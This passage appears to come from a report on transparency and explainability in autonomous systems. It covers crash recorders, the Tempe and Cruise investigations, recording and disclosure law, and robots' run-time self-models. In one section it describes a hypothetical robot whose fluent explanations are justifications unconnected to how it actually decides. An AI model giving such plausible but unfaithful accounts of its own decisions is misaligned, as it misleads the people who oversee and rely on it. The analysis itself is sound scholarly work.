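A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A robot with a decent manual therefore complies even if it keeps no log and nobody has certified it. Winfield and colleagues concede that calling a system simply "compliant" would be misleading, and they want its scores for every group reported. They leave the choice of adequate levels to an ethical risk assessment. In their example, nextVac carries out this assessment itself. The draft gives buyers and regulators a way to measure transparency, but it does not specify how much transparency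 a dangerous machine must have.

The drafters also disagreed about whether a log is enough or the system should interpret it. Turning the log into an explanation may introduce errors or bias, so an investigator may prefer the raw data, although a passenger has little use for it.

### The ethical black box

The investigators' scale draws heavily on a 2017 proposal by Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, they proposed fitting every robot and autonomous system with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The device would keep a continuous, timestamped record of what the robot senses, what it commands its motors to do and the relevant parts of its internal state. They called it "ethical" because it is meant to help establish who is responsible when a robot causes harm.

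A conventional crash recorder stores data such as speed and braking, which is enough to reconstruct how the car moved. An autonomous car's movements depend on how its software interprets the scene, so investigators also need to know how the software classified each object, what it predicted the object would do and which plan it chose. In IEEE terms, this raises the information they need from level 2 to level 4.

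Winfield and Jirotka argued that the public is unlikely to trust autonomous systems without such a recorder. The comparison with aviation gives this some support, although passengers never see the recordings. They depend on independent investigators to retrieve the data, publish their findings and recommend changes. Winfield and colleagues credit this whole process, including the recorder, with helping to make commercial flying safe.

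### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the software labelled the woman and predicted her path.

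| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
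| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Every time Uber's software changed the object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not tell that the object was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough to yield a prediction, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never labelled the woman crossing the road a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

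The car had plenty of room to stop when its radar first detected the pedestrian. It was a little over 100 metres away, judging by its speed and the distances in the NTSB's timeline, and needed about 41 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. By the time the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. It then held off braking for a further second, a delay Uber had built in for fear of false alarms, and the operator received no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

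Video alone, which is all that level 1 requires, would have misled investigators. In the forward-facing camera's recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision. But NTSB staff who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggests, and the log shows that the car had detected her long before she appeared in the recording.

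The car's data satisfied level 2 for investigators. Their content went beyond that level, because they included labels, predicted paths and planned actions, which amount to high-level decisions and some of the reasons for them. Uber also produced a playback of the data at the NTSB's request, similar to the playback described in level 5. But level 3 requires a standard format, and Uber's proprietary system probably did not use one, so on a strict reading the data met only level 2.

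The timeline gives each label but not the features of the sensor data that produced it. Investigators also had to know how Uber had designed the software to understand why a new label spoiled the prediction. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, which supports the view that inspection is often the most practical way to find a repair.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. An inward-facing camera showed that she had spent 34% of her driving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. Uber had a policy of spot-checking such footage, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it could not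 supply records showing whether or when it had checked for phone use. Those records, which no recorder in the car could have supplied, are closest to the audit trails on the lawyers' scale in the IEEE draft.

The levels for users would not have helped the operator either. They cover what people can learn in advance and ask afterwards, but she needed a warning while there was still time to brake.

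### San Francisco, 2023

Five years later, on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM). Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from a legal report and a technical report that Cruise had commissioned. The car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

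The technical investigators again had detailed data, which showed that the software last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. They also found that, 4.8 seconds before impact, its predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. On this evidence the Cruise car also reached level 2 for investigators and met much of levels 3 and 4. A log of reasons would have recorded "side impact" as the reason for pulling over. Because that entry would have reported the software's reasoning accurately but misdescribed the accident, investigators need the sensor data as well as the reasons.

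Cruise recorded the crash far better than it disclosed it to officials. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Staff who briefed officials that day planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and they did not mention the dragging in the initial meetings with regulators. In three of the briefings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Cruise gave journalists a version that ended before its car hit the pedestrian.

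The law firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the officials, so its finding that Cruise had intended to reveal everything rests mainly on the company's own documents and what its own people said. Smith (2024) adds that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

Cruise also had to describe the crash in writing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company's first report left out the dragging, and a second report ten days after the crash did not correct it. Yet employees had sent NHTSA the complete video on the day of the first report. Smith notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report.

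No level in the IEEE draft measures whether a company shares what its recorders hold. The definition of transparency covers this with the word "honest", and the written reports did not meet that standard, however good the recorder was. The video was accurate, but officials could learn about the dragging from it only if it played to the end and they noticed what was happening under the car.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, in *NHTSA*) and a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, but California's regulators also considered the cars a danger to the public, and Koopman identifies serious technical faults, such as the car moving again without waiting for the remote staff.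 Still, the case shows a weakness in relying on competent others to inspect these systems for the public, since they may know only what the company chooses to tell them.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The legal duties to record, disclose and explain are easy to confuse. A duty to record requires a company to keep data. A duty to disclose requires it to give data or facts to someone else, such as a regulator. Cruise broke a duty to disclose, although it had kept the data. A duty to explain requires a company to state the reasons for a decision in terms the recipient can follow.

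The European Union's AI Act sets record-keeping and transparency requirements, mainly for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 13 requires manufacturers to give the organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

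Most of these duties have not started. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little effect before December 2027. Article 50 also took effect in August 2026. Among other things, it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and it resembles level 1 for the public in the IEEE draft.

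Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Manufacturers therefore still lack an official European standard for logs under the Act.

Cars and most robots will come under these requirements only indirectly. The Act leaves road vehicles to vehicle law, but since 27 July 2026 the European Commission has had to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Under the July amendment, the Commission must also add matching requirements, including those on logs, to the rules for machinery, which includes industrial robots. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

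A rejected mortgage applicant like the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined would have a right to an explanation under the EU AI Act, because Annex III covers creditworthiness. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi would not, even though she might want to know the reasons just as much. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, may give her some help. It allows courts to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, in an understandable form, to an injured person with a plausible claim.

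Many countries follow United Nations vehicle regulations, two of which have covered recording since 2021. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a log of events such as the system switching on or prompting the driver to take over, which mainly helps to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. Regulation 160 covers conventional crash recorders. Neither requires a car to store the reasons for its decisions.

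A UN forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules rest on a safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also equip each vehicle with a data recorder, monitor its performance on the road and report on it. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice on 30 July that gives countries six months to object to the draft regulation. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object, and it cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027.

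The requirements for what the recorder must store were still under discussion in the spring. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposal to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. If the trigger is the first impact, that window would have covered the whole period when Uber's car detected the woman in Tempe. In San Francisco, it would have begun just after the pedestrian entered the crosswalk and ended 1.8 seconds before the car came to rest with her underneath.

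CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from the European car suppliers' association, warns that excessive recording would inflate storage costs. The cost depends heavily on the type of data. If a car stored two kilobytes of labels, predictions and plans ten times a second, an hour of driving would take up 72 megabytes. Continuous video from eight cameras, at five megabits a second each, would need 18 gigabytes, or 250 times as much. The data that explained the Tempe crash were mostly labels, predictions and plans, which are cheaper to store than video.

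The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the strictest of these laws on disclosure. It lets the government require companies to collect and share data, and makes it a crime for them to withhold safety information or give false safety information. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. Cruise's first report is the kind of conduct the Act targets. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame, much as the NTSB does. In 2025 the government said it would bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

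| Law | Record | Disclose | Explain | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | Instructions to organisations that use the system, logs to authorities on request | Main elements of a decision, to the person affected, for most Annex III uses | Main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UN Regulations 157 and 160 | System events and crash data | Data must be retrievable after a crash | No duty towards individuals | In force |
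| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Data recorder in each vehicle | Performance reports to authorities | Safety case for the system as a whole | Cannot take effect before the end of January 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Data the government specifies | Safety information, with criminal penalties for misleading or withholding | Inspectors look for causes; no general right for individuals | Full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |

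## How interpretability differs from explainability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a system's own structures lead from input to action. Explainability is a system's capacity to tell a particular person, truthfully and understandably, why it acted as it did. The decision tree in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage case is interpretable because an auditor can follow an application through the tree's questions to the final decision. But a rejected applicant still needs a person or program to turn her path through the tree into a reason she can understand.

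In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) describe interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model and explainability as an active one. Interpretability is how much sense a model makes to an observer as it stands, whereas explainability involves an action or procedure that clarifies how the model works. Engineers can therefore build a system that has one without the other. In the IEEE draft, a log of reasons gives investigators something to interpret, while the "why did you just do that?" function gives users an explanation.

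### Rival definitions

Researchers disagree about how interpretability relates to explainability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature. Some authors think interpretability comes first, since seeing a model's mechanism explains its outputs by default. Others, including Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) in *Explaining Explanations*, hold that explainable models are always interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable. The rest treat the words as synonyms. Practitioners are also inconsistent. Of 15 interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven considered the terms interchangeable and ten said that interpretability concerns a model's inner workings, so at least two held both views.

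Some of the disagreement is only about terminology. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2017) equates interpretability with explainability. But he reserves "explanation" for explicitly explaining a decision to people, so he makes much the same distinction in different words.

In the IEEE draft, Winfield and colleagues distinguish the terms differently, using "explainability" for transparency that non-experts can understand. A set of rules simple enough for any passenger to read would count as explainability even if the car never answered a question, but an answer that only an engineer could understand would not.

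Authors also differ on who or what must give the explanation. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) requires that something produce an explanation, not just that one exist in theory. The explanation may come from the system itself, another system or a human expert. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) calls a system self-explainable only if it explains itself. In its example, Bob fails to get a coffee from a smart machine, and his smart home app later tells him that the machine was still cleaning itself. The coffee machine is not self-explainable because the explanation came from the app.

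Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, a review from Kiel University, are more lenient on this point. They define self-explainability as "the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime" and accept an external component as part of an extended system, so Bob's machine and app would qualify together. They are stricter about content, requiring an explanation to give the features that led to the behaviour, at least one reason for it and the steps that shaped it. Logs, heatmaps and rankings of important inputs do not qualify, because the reader still has to work out the reason. Of the 105 studies they reviewed, 56 defined explainability explicitly or implicitly, and 24 described something that met the review's definition, often only as a concept.

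Beyer and colleagues also propose a scale from 0 to 5, on which a system that explains itself only when asked reaches level 1 at most. To reach level 2, it must recognise by itself which behaviour needs explaining. By this standard, the IEEE draft's "why" function would not make a robot self-explainable. That seems too strict, since a passenger who asks and gets a true answer has what she wanted, and it goes beyond their own definition. Unprompted explanations mainly help people who do not know there is anything to ask about.

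### Ways of following a mechanism

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, three of which concern how a model works. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove it will settle on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models under these three headings and calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

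A model can mislead people even when they can read its parts. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts flu risk from a weighted sum of facts about a patient. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weakened immune system. If it leaves those factors out, vaccination may appear to raise the risk, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated. Someone who reads that weight correctly learns what the model computes, but could draw a dangerous conclusion about vaccines.

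These three ideas concern intrinsic interpretability, which comes from the model's structure. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the decision. For example, a second, simpler model may imitate the first, or a program may highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. Here, "post-hoc" means that a separate method produces the explanation, although Leue and colleagues use the term for any explanation given after the event. An explanation that a car reads from its own decision record an hour after braking is therefore still intrinsic.

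Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants designers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and disputes the common belief that this reduces accuracy. Post-hoc explanation uses a second model to explain the original. Rudin argues that the second model must be wrong somewhere, because nobody would need the original if the two matched completely. If they match 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, and users may not know which.

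A second model can also match the first model's predictions for the wrong reason. Rudin describes a program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal record. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could imitate the program fairly well with a rule that people are likely to be arrested because they are black. That rule would be wrong about how the program made its predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts.

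Rudin's argument applies to models that approximate a whole system, but not to every short explanation. A short explanation has to be incomplete, but it can still be true. For example, "The car braked because the light was red" may be correct even though it leaves out nearly everything the car computed.

### What people ask for

Miller reports four main findings on how people explain things to each other. Three of them, that explanations are contrastive, selected and social, bear directly on how a machine should answer.

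An explanation is contrastive because people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving it closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

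A useful explanation of what the car did at the red light depends on the foil, the alternative that the question contrasts with what happened. The car stopped rather than driving on because the light was red. It braked gently rather than hard because it had 40 metres to stop and another car was close behind. It waited at the line rather than turning off because its destination was straight ahead. All three reasons could come from the same plan, but each answers a different question and would be useless as a reply to the other two.

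Explanations are selected, in that people pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number, influenced by their biases. They are also social, as part of a conversation in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes. Miller also finds that people prefer causes to probabilities, so telling a passenger that the car brakes at most junctions like this one is unlikely to satisfy her.

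These findings support the distinction between the two properties. Miller argues that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is not yet explaining, because most laypeople cannot be expected to understand it. However, his survey deals with everyday explanation, and it fits a passenger better than a crash investigator. He also cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who deny that every why-question has a foil. They hold that some people just want to know how an event came about, and that the answer must trace an unbroken chain of causes. The timeline of the Tempe crash is closer to this kind of answer.

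### Complete or comprehensible

A full account of a neural network's decision is easy to produce but too long for anyone to use. According to Gilpin and colleagues, ResNet, a network that classifies images, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on a single picture. A printout of every operation would explain the result completely, but reading it at one operation a second would take more than 300 years. Selecting only the relevant operations may not solve the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even a faithful circuit, the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, can be too large to understand.

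Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. "It saw a red light" is easy to understand but does not tell a passenger what the car will do at a flashing amber one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) summarises user studies that found advantages to both more complete and simpler explanations. In one study, more complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. In another, people given longer explanations found it harder to work out a house-price model's result correctly. These results need not conflict, since the participants had different tasks.

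An explanation that is easy to accept may not be honest. Miller notes that a convincing explanation may serve better than the most likely one if the goal is to win someone's trust. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to increase trust by offering a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand. They want systems to offer more detailed versions as well, so that people can choose a more complete explanation even if it is harder to understand.

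An explanation can more easily be both short and true when it answers a contrastive question, such as why a car braked gently rather than hard. A program only has to find what would have made the car brake hard instead. The answer can be complete for that question even though it covers a tiny part of what the car computed.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Can a person follow the mechanism? | Can a person get a true answer? |
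|---|---|---|
| A knowledge base of ten thousand readable rules | Each rule, but not the whole | Only if something picks out the rules that mattered |
| A network of three neurons | Yes | Not from the network itself |
| A robot whose fluent reasons have no connection to its controller | Not from what it says | No |
| A decision tree shown to a bystander who cannot read one | An expert can, the bystander cannot | Not from the tree itself |

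A knowledge base of ten thousand rules is decomposable but not simulatable. As *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes, nobody can work out a decision in their head from a very large number of rules, however simple each one is. Ten thousand rules form about 50 million pairs, and any pair might interact. A single decision may still be easy to follow, because a large model can reach it through a short calculation, a distinction Lipton draws. For example, a balanced tree of yes-or-no questions can reach any of ten thousand verdicts in at most 14 steps. A program that extracts those steps lets a person follow the decision, and it can also explain the decision if it selects what she needs to know.

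Suppose a small robot is controlled by three neurons and has a sensor on each side that reports 1 for an obstacle and 0 for none. The first neuron fires if the two readings add up to more than 0.5, and the second fires if they add up to more than 1.5. The output neuron fires, and the robot turns, if the first neuron fires and the second does not. The robot therefore turns when there is an obstacle on exactly one side, and anyone can check all four cases by hand. This network has two layers and is easier to follow than the ten thousand rules, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class multi-layer networks as opaque at every level.

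If the inputs were two unlabelled numbers computed from a camera image, the arithmetic would be just as easy to follow, but nobody would know what the numbers represented. The network would still be simulatable in Lipton's sense, but no longer decomposable. With either kind of input, the network outputs only a signal to turn or not to turn, without an explanation, though an engineer could provide one.

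Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another generates explanations of the strategy. Its designers trained the second model to imitate explanations that human players had given, so its output may sound plausible without describing how the first model decides. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, would call such an account a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is right but need not have any connection to how the system made it. The system may sometimes name the real cause by chance, but that doesn't show that it can do so reliably. Its explanations also don't show whether the first model is interpretable. Finding out whether the stated reasons are faithful to how that model decides takes separate tests.

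Leue and colleagues would exclude this robot by definition, because they propose that only "provably correct" information should count as an explanation. That definition is too strict, because a self-driving car that relies on learned perception rarely has a provably correct model of the street. If the car mistakes a shop sign for a red light and stops, "I detected a red light" is still a true account of why it stopped. An explanation has to describe the decision accurately, and it can do so even when the decision rests on an error.

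A delivery robot stops in front of a pedestrian, and someone shows her the decision tree that made it stop. The tree is interpretable to an engineer but not to her, so interpretability depends on the observer as well as the model. A sentence taken from the path through the tree, such as "it stops when anyone comes within a metre", would explain the stop to her. The wording also matters. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite research in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given natural frequencies, such as "3 in 100".

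### A readable model and an unanswered question

An autonomous system that acts on an explicit model is more like the ten thousand rules than the fluent robot. Its planner uses the model's readable entries, so an answer drawn from them can be faithful, at least for the planner's part in the decision. But the entries are not themselves answers to people's questions.

Suppose the traffic light has turned green but the car is still waiting, and the passenger asks why. The model lists dozens of objects, including the green light and a cyclist passing on the right, whom she cannot see from her seat. To give her a useful answer, a program has to work out that she expected the car to drive off, find the entry for the cyclist who prevented it, and put the reason into words. If she asks a minute later, the program also needs an old copy of the model, because at ten updates a second the car has replaced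 it about 600 times. Beyer and colleagues describe several designs for producing such explanations, including MAB-EX, a loop that monitors a system, analyses its behaviour, builds an explanation and delivers it.

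## Models a system keeps of itself while it runs

The UX-1 is a spherical robot, half a metre across, built to explore flooded mines. People can hardly intervene there, so the robot has to cope by itself when a part breaks. In *Functional Self-Awareness and Metacontrol for Underwater Robot Autonomy*, Aguado, Milosevic and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated UX-1 an explicit model of its own parts and their functions, then made one of its eight thrusters fail. The robot's software used the model to work out which ways of moving depended on that thruster and switched to one that did not. The model entries it used can also explain the switch, just as a self-driving car's entry for a passing cyclist can explain why the car is still waiting at a green light.

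Many robots can recover from a fault without a model of themselves. Aguado and colleagues point out that engineers normally use their knowledge of which function needs which component to write the recovery code, but don't give the robot that knowledge. The robot therefore has no record of why the recovery makes sense.

### What makes a model a run-time model

A run-time model is an explicit description of a system, with entries that a program can look up and a person can read. The running system keeps the model up to date, and changing the model changes the system. Blair, Bencomo and France (2009) call this two-way link a causal connection in *Models@run.time*.

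*MROS* (Rezende Silva, Bozhinoski and colleagues, 2023) describes both directions of the link in a mobile robot on a factory floor. Small programs called observers measure the robot's energy level and risk of collision, and the software updates the model with their readings. If the readings no longer meet the requirements, the software picks another of 27 predefined combinations of settings, such as maximum speed and acceleration, and restarts the navigation program with the new settings. In earlier tests of this robot, adaptation raised the share of successful missions from 65.2% to 78.5%.

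Several familiar things meet only some of the conditions:

| Description | Explicit? | Updated from the running system? | Does changing it change the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design document | Yes | No | No |
| Settings file that a program reads at start-up | Yes | No | Yes, after a restart |
| Monitoring display | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activity inside a neural network | No | Yes | Yes |
| The UX-1's model of itself | Yes | Yes, for its current state | Yes |

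A design document for the UX-1 robot would list four thrusters for moving forward. If one failed after launch, the document would no longer be accurate, so nobody could use it alone to explain what the robot did next. A monitoring display would show the failure, but the robot does not use the display to decide what to do, so an explanation based on the display could leave out the real reason for a decision.

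An engineer can test the causal connection by marking a healthy thruster as failed in the UX-1's model, which should make the robot stop using that thruster. If the robot keeps using it, it is not acting on that entry, and an explanation that cites the entry is false.

### The loop that keeps the model current

Most self-adapting systems of this kind follow a loop called MAPE-K, which grew out of IBM's work on self-managing computers in the early 2000s. It stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge. The loop resembles the cycle of functions that Sifakis and Harel describe for a self-driving car, but it deals mainly with the machine itself.

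In the UX-1, an ordinary controller steers the robot. A second program, the metacontroller, supervises that controller and runs the loop:

- *Monitor:* an observer reports that a thruster has failed or that the robot has changed direction.
- *Analyse:* a reasoning program applies rules to the model to find out whether the robot can still do what it is supposed to do.
- *Plan:* if it can't, the metacontroller chooses another configuration from those in the model.
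- *Execute:* the metacontroller sends the new configuration to the ordinary controller.

The knowledge is the run-time model, which all four steps share. In *ROSA*, a more recent framework (Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues, 2025), the components that carry out the steps exchange data only through the knowledge base. This helps with explanation, because any exchange between the planner and the executor that influences an adaptation must appear there.

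### What changes when thruster T0 fails

The UX-1's model uses a vocabulary called TOMASys (Teleological and Ontological Metamodel for Autonomous Systems). A metamodel defines the kinds of entries a model can contain. TOMASys is called "teleological" because it records the purpose of each part as well as what parts there are.

A *function* is something the robot can do, such as move forward. A *function design* is one way of doing it, such as moving forward with all four of the thrusters that push in that direction. A *component* is a part that a design may need, such as a thruster. An *objective* is a function the robot has to perform now, and a *function grounding* is the design it is currently using for that objective. *Quality attributes* describe how well a design should work and how well it is working.

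According to *Runtime Architecture and Task Plan Co-Adaptation for Autonomous Robots with Metaplan* (2023), engineers fix the functions and designs in advance, and the system creates the objectives and groundings as it runs. TOMASys therefore stores both a record of what the robot is doing and the design knowledge that robots usually lack.

The UX-1 has four thrusters for moving forwards and backwards (T0, T2, T4 and T6) and four for moving up and down. These groupings follow the table and diagrams in the article by Aguado and colleagues; the article's text swaps them in places. The model contains five designs for forward motion, one that uses all four thrusters and four that each omit one.

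When T0 fails during the trip along a tunnel, the observer reports it and the metacontroller marks the component as failed. Three rules then apply:

1. If a failed component belongs to the design in use, the function grounding is in error.
2. If a function grounding is in error, so is the objective it serves.
3. If a design requires a failed component, that design is unavailable.

When an objective is in error, the metacontroller searches for a new design. It discards the unavailable designs and selects the one with the best expected performance from the rest. Here only one is left, because four of the five designs depend on T0.

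| Entry | Before the failure | After the rules | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component T0 | Working | Failed | Failed |
| Design with all four thrusters | Available | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Designs without T2, T4 or T6 | Available | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Design without T0 | Available | Available | Available |
| Function grounding | All four thrusters | All four thrusters, in error | T2, T4 and T6 |
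| Objective: move forward | No error | In error | No error |
| Expected performance | High | High | Low |

Each design has a matrix that sets how the controller divides force among the thrusters. With all four thrusters working, each has a weight of 0.5 for forward motion. In the matrix without T0, the other thruster on the same side, T2, keeps its weight of 0.5, and the two on the opposite side drop to 0.25 each. Both sides still push equally hard, so the robot does not turn, but the total forward force is halved.

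The new configuration took effect 1.81 seconds after the failure. The robot completed its route in 168.7 seconds, compared with 70.2 seconds when nothing failed. It took 203.2 seconds with a simpler remedy, which was to switch off the matching thruster on the other side as well.

If the operator asks why the robot has slowed down, a program could work backwards through the table and answer, "Thruster T0 has failed, and every other way of moving forward needs it, so the robot is using the remaining three at reduced power." If the operator asks why it does not use all four, the program could cite the third rule. Aguado and colleagues demonstrate the switch but not such answers, so someone would still have to write this program.

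The answers also lack depth. The model records that T0 failed, but not whether debris blocked it or water got in. It ranks designs higher if an engineer has labelled them as having high expected performance, but it contains no justification for those labels.

### The same behaviour without a model

A programmer could get the same behaviour with ordinary code that loads a particular matrix if T0 fails. Aguado and colleagues acknowledge this but argue for the model on engineering grounds. They estimate that such code would have to handle 20 cases, one for each combination of ten thruster configurations and two directions of movement, while their 13 general rules stay the same when engineers add another component or design. They concede that the difference may be small for a robot this simple.

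*SUAVE* (Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulated test bed that gives self-adapting software a common task, so the two approaches can be compared. An underwater robot with six thrusters has to find a pipeline on the seabed and follow it. During the mission a thruster fails, and the software switches from normal motion to a design that recovers the thruster. The water also turns cloudy and clear again. When it is cloudy, the robot searches closer to the seabed, where the camera covers less ground but can still see the pipeline.

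In the ROSA study, Rezende Silva and colleagues ran the mission 100 times with each of several kinds of software. These included Metacontrol, the approach used in the UX-1, and a behaviour tree, a hand-designed structure of conditions and actions with the adaptation logic written into it.

| Adaptation software | Average time to find the pipeline | Average length inspected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174.8 s | 33.2 m |
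| Behaviour tree | 84.1 s | 62.7 m |
| Metacontrol | 89.2 s | 60.6 m |
| ROSA | 85.1 s | 60.8 m |

All three kinds of adaptation helped a great deal, and about equally. The choice of configuration also matters. In the original SUAVE experiment, software that picked configurations at random inspected less than 4 metres of pipe. But the run-time models did not outperform the behaviour tree, and they reacted more slowly. The case for them has to rest on how easily they can be reused and what users can learn by querying them. For example, a user can query ROSA's knowledge base to check whether the robot could carry out an inspection with its battery below 50%.

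### From adapting to explaining

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) adapts the MAPE-K loop to produce explanations for people. The adapted loop, MAB-EX, keeps monitoring and analysis but replaces planning and executing with building an explanation and presenting it.

Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, describe how a system can explain its own behaviour. The system monitors what it does and determines whether somebody needs an explanation, which may depend on how rare the situation is or how much experience the user has. To build the explanation, it finds its current state in an *explanation model*, which represents how events cause the system's reactions, and traces the events that led to that state. Finally, it puts the explanation into a form that suits the recipient.

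In the UX-1, the analysis might flag the sudden loss of speed as something the operator will wonder about. The build step would trace the loss from the new matrix back to the failure of T0. The operator might then get a one-sentence explanation, while a maintenance engineer might get the component's status and both matrices.

Building and presenting are separate steps because the same information can suit one person and be useless to another. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a research seminar report (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), gives the example of a navigation system that routes a car off the motorway and back on at the next junction. The traffic message log shows an accident on the stretch in between. The log would be a perfect explanation for an engineer, but most drivers would do better with an accident symbol on the map.

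### Explanation models from design models

Constructing the explanation model takes a good deal of work. Schwammberger and Klös propose to derive it from models that engineers have already written to specify and check the system. They use timed automata, diagrams in which a system moves between a few states under conditions that may involve clocks.

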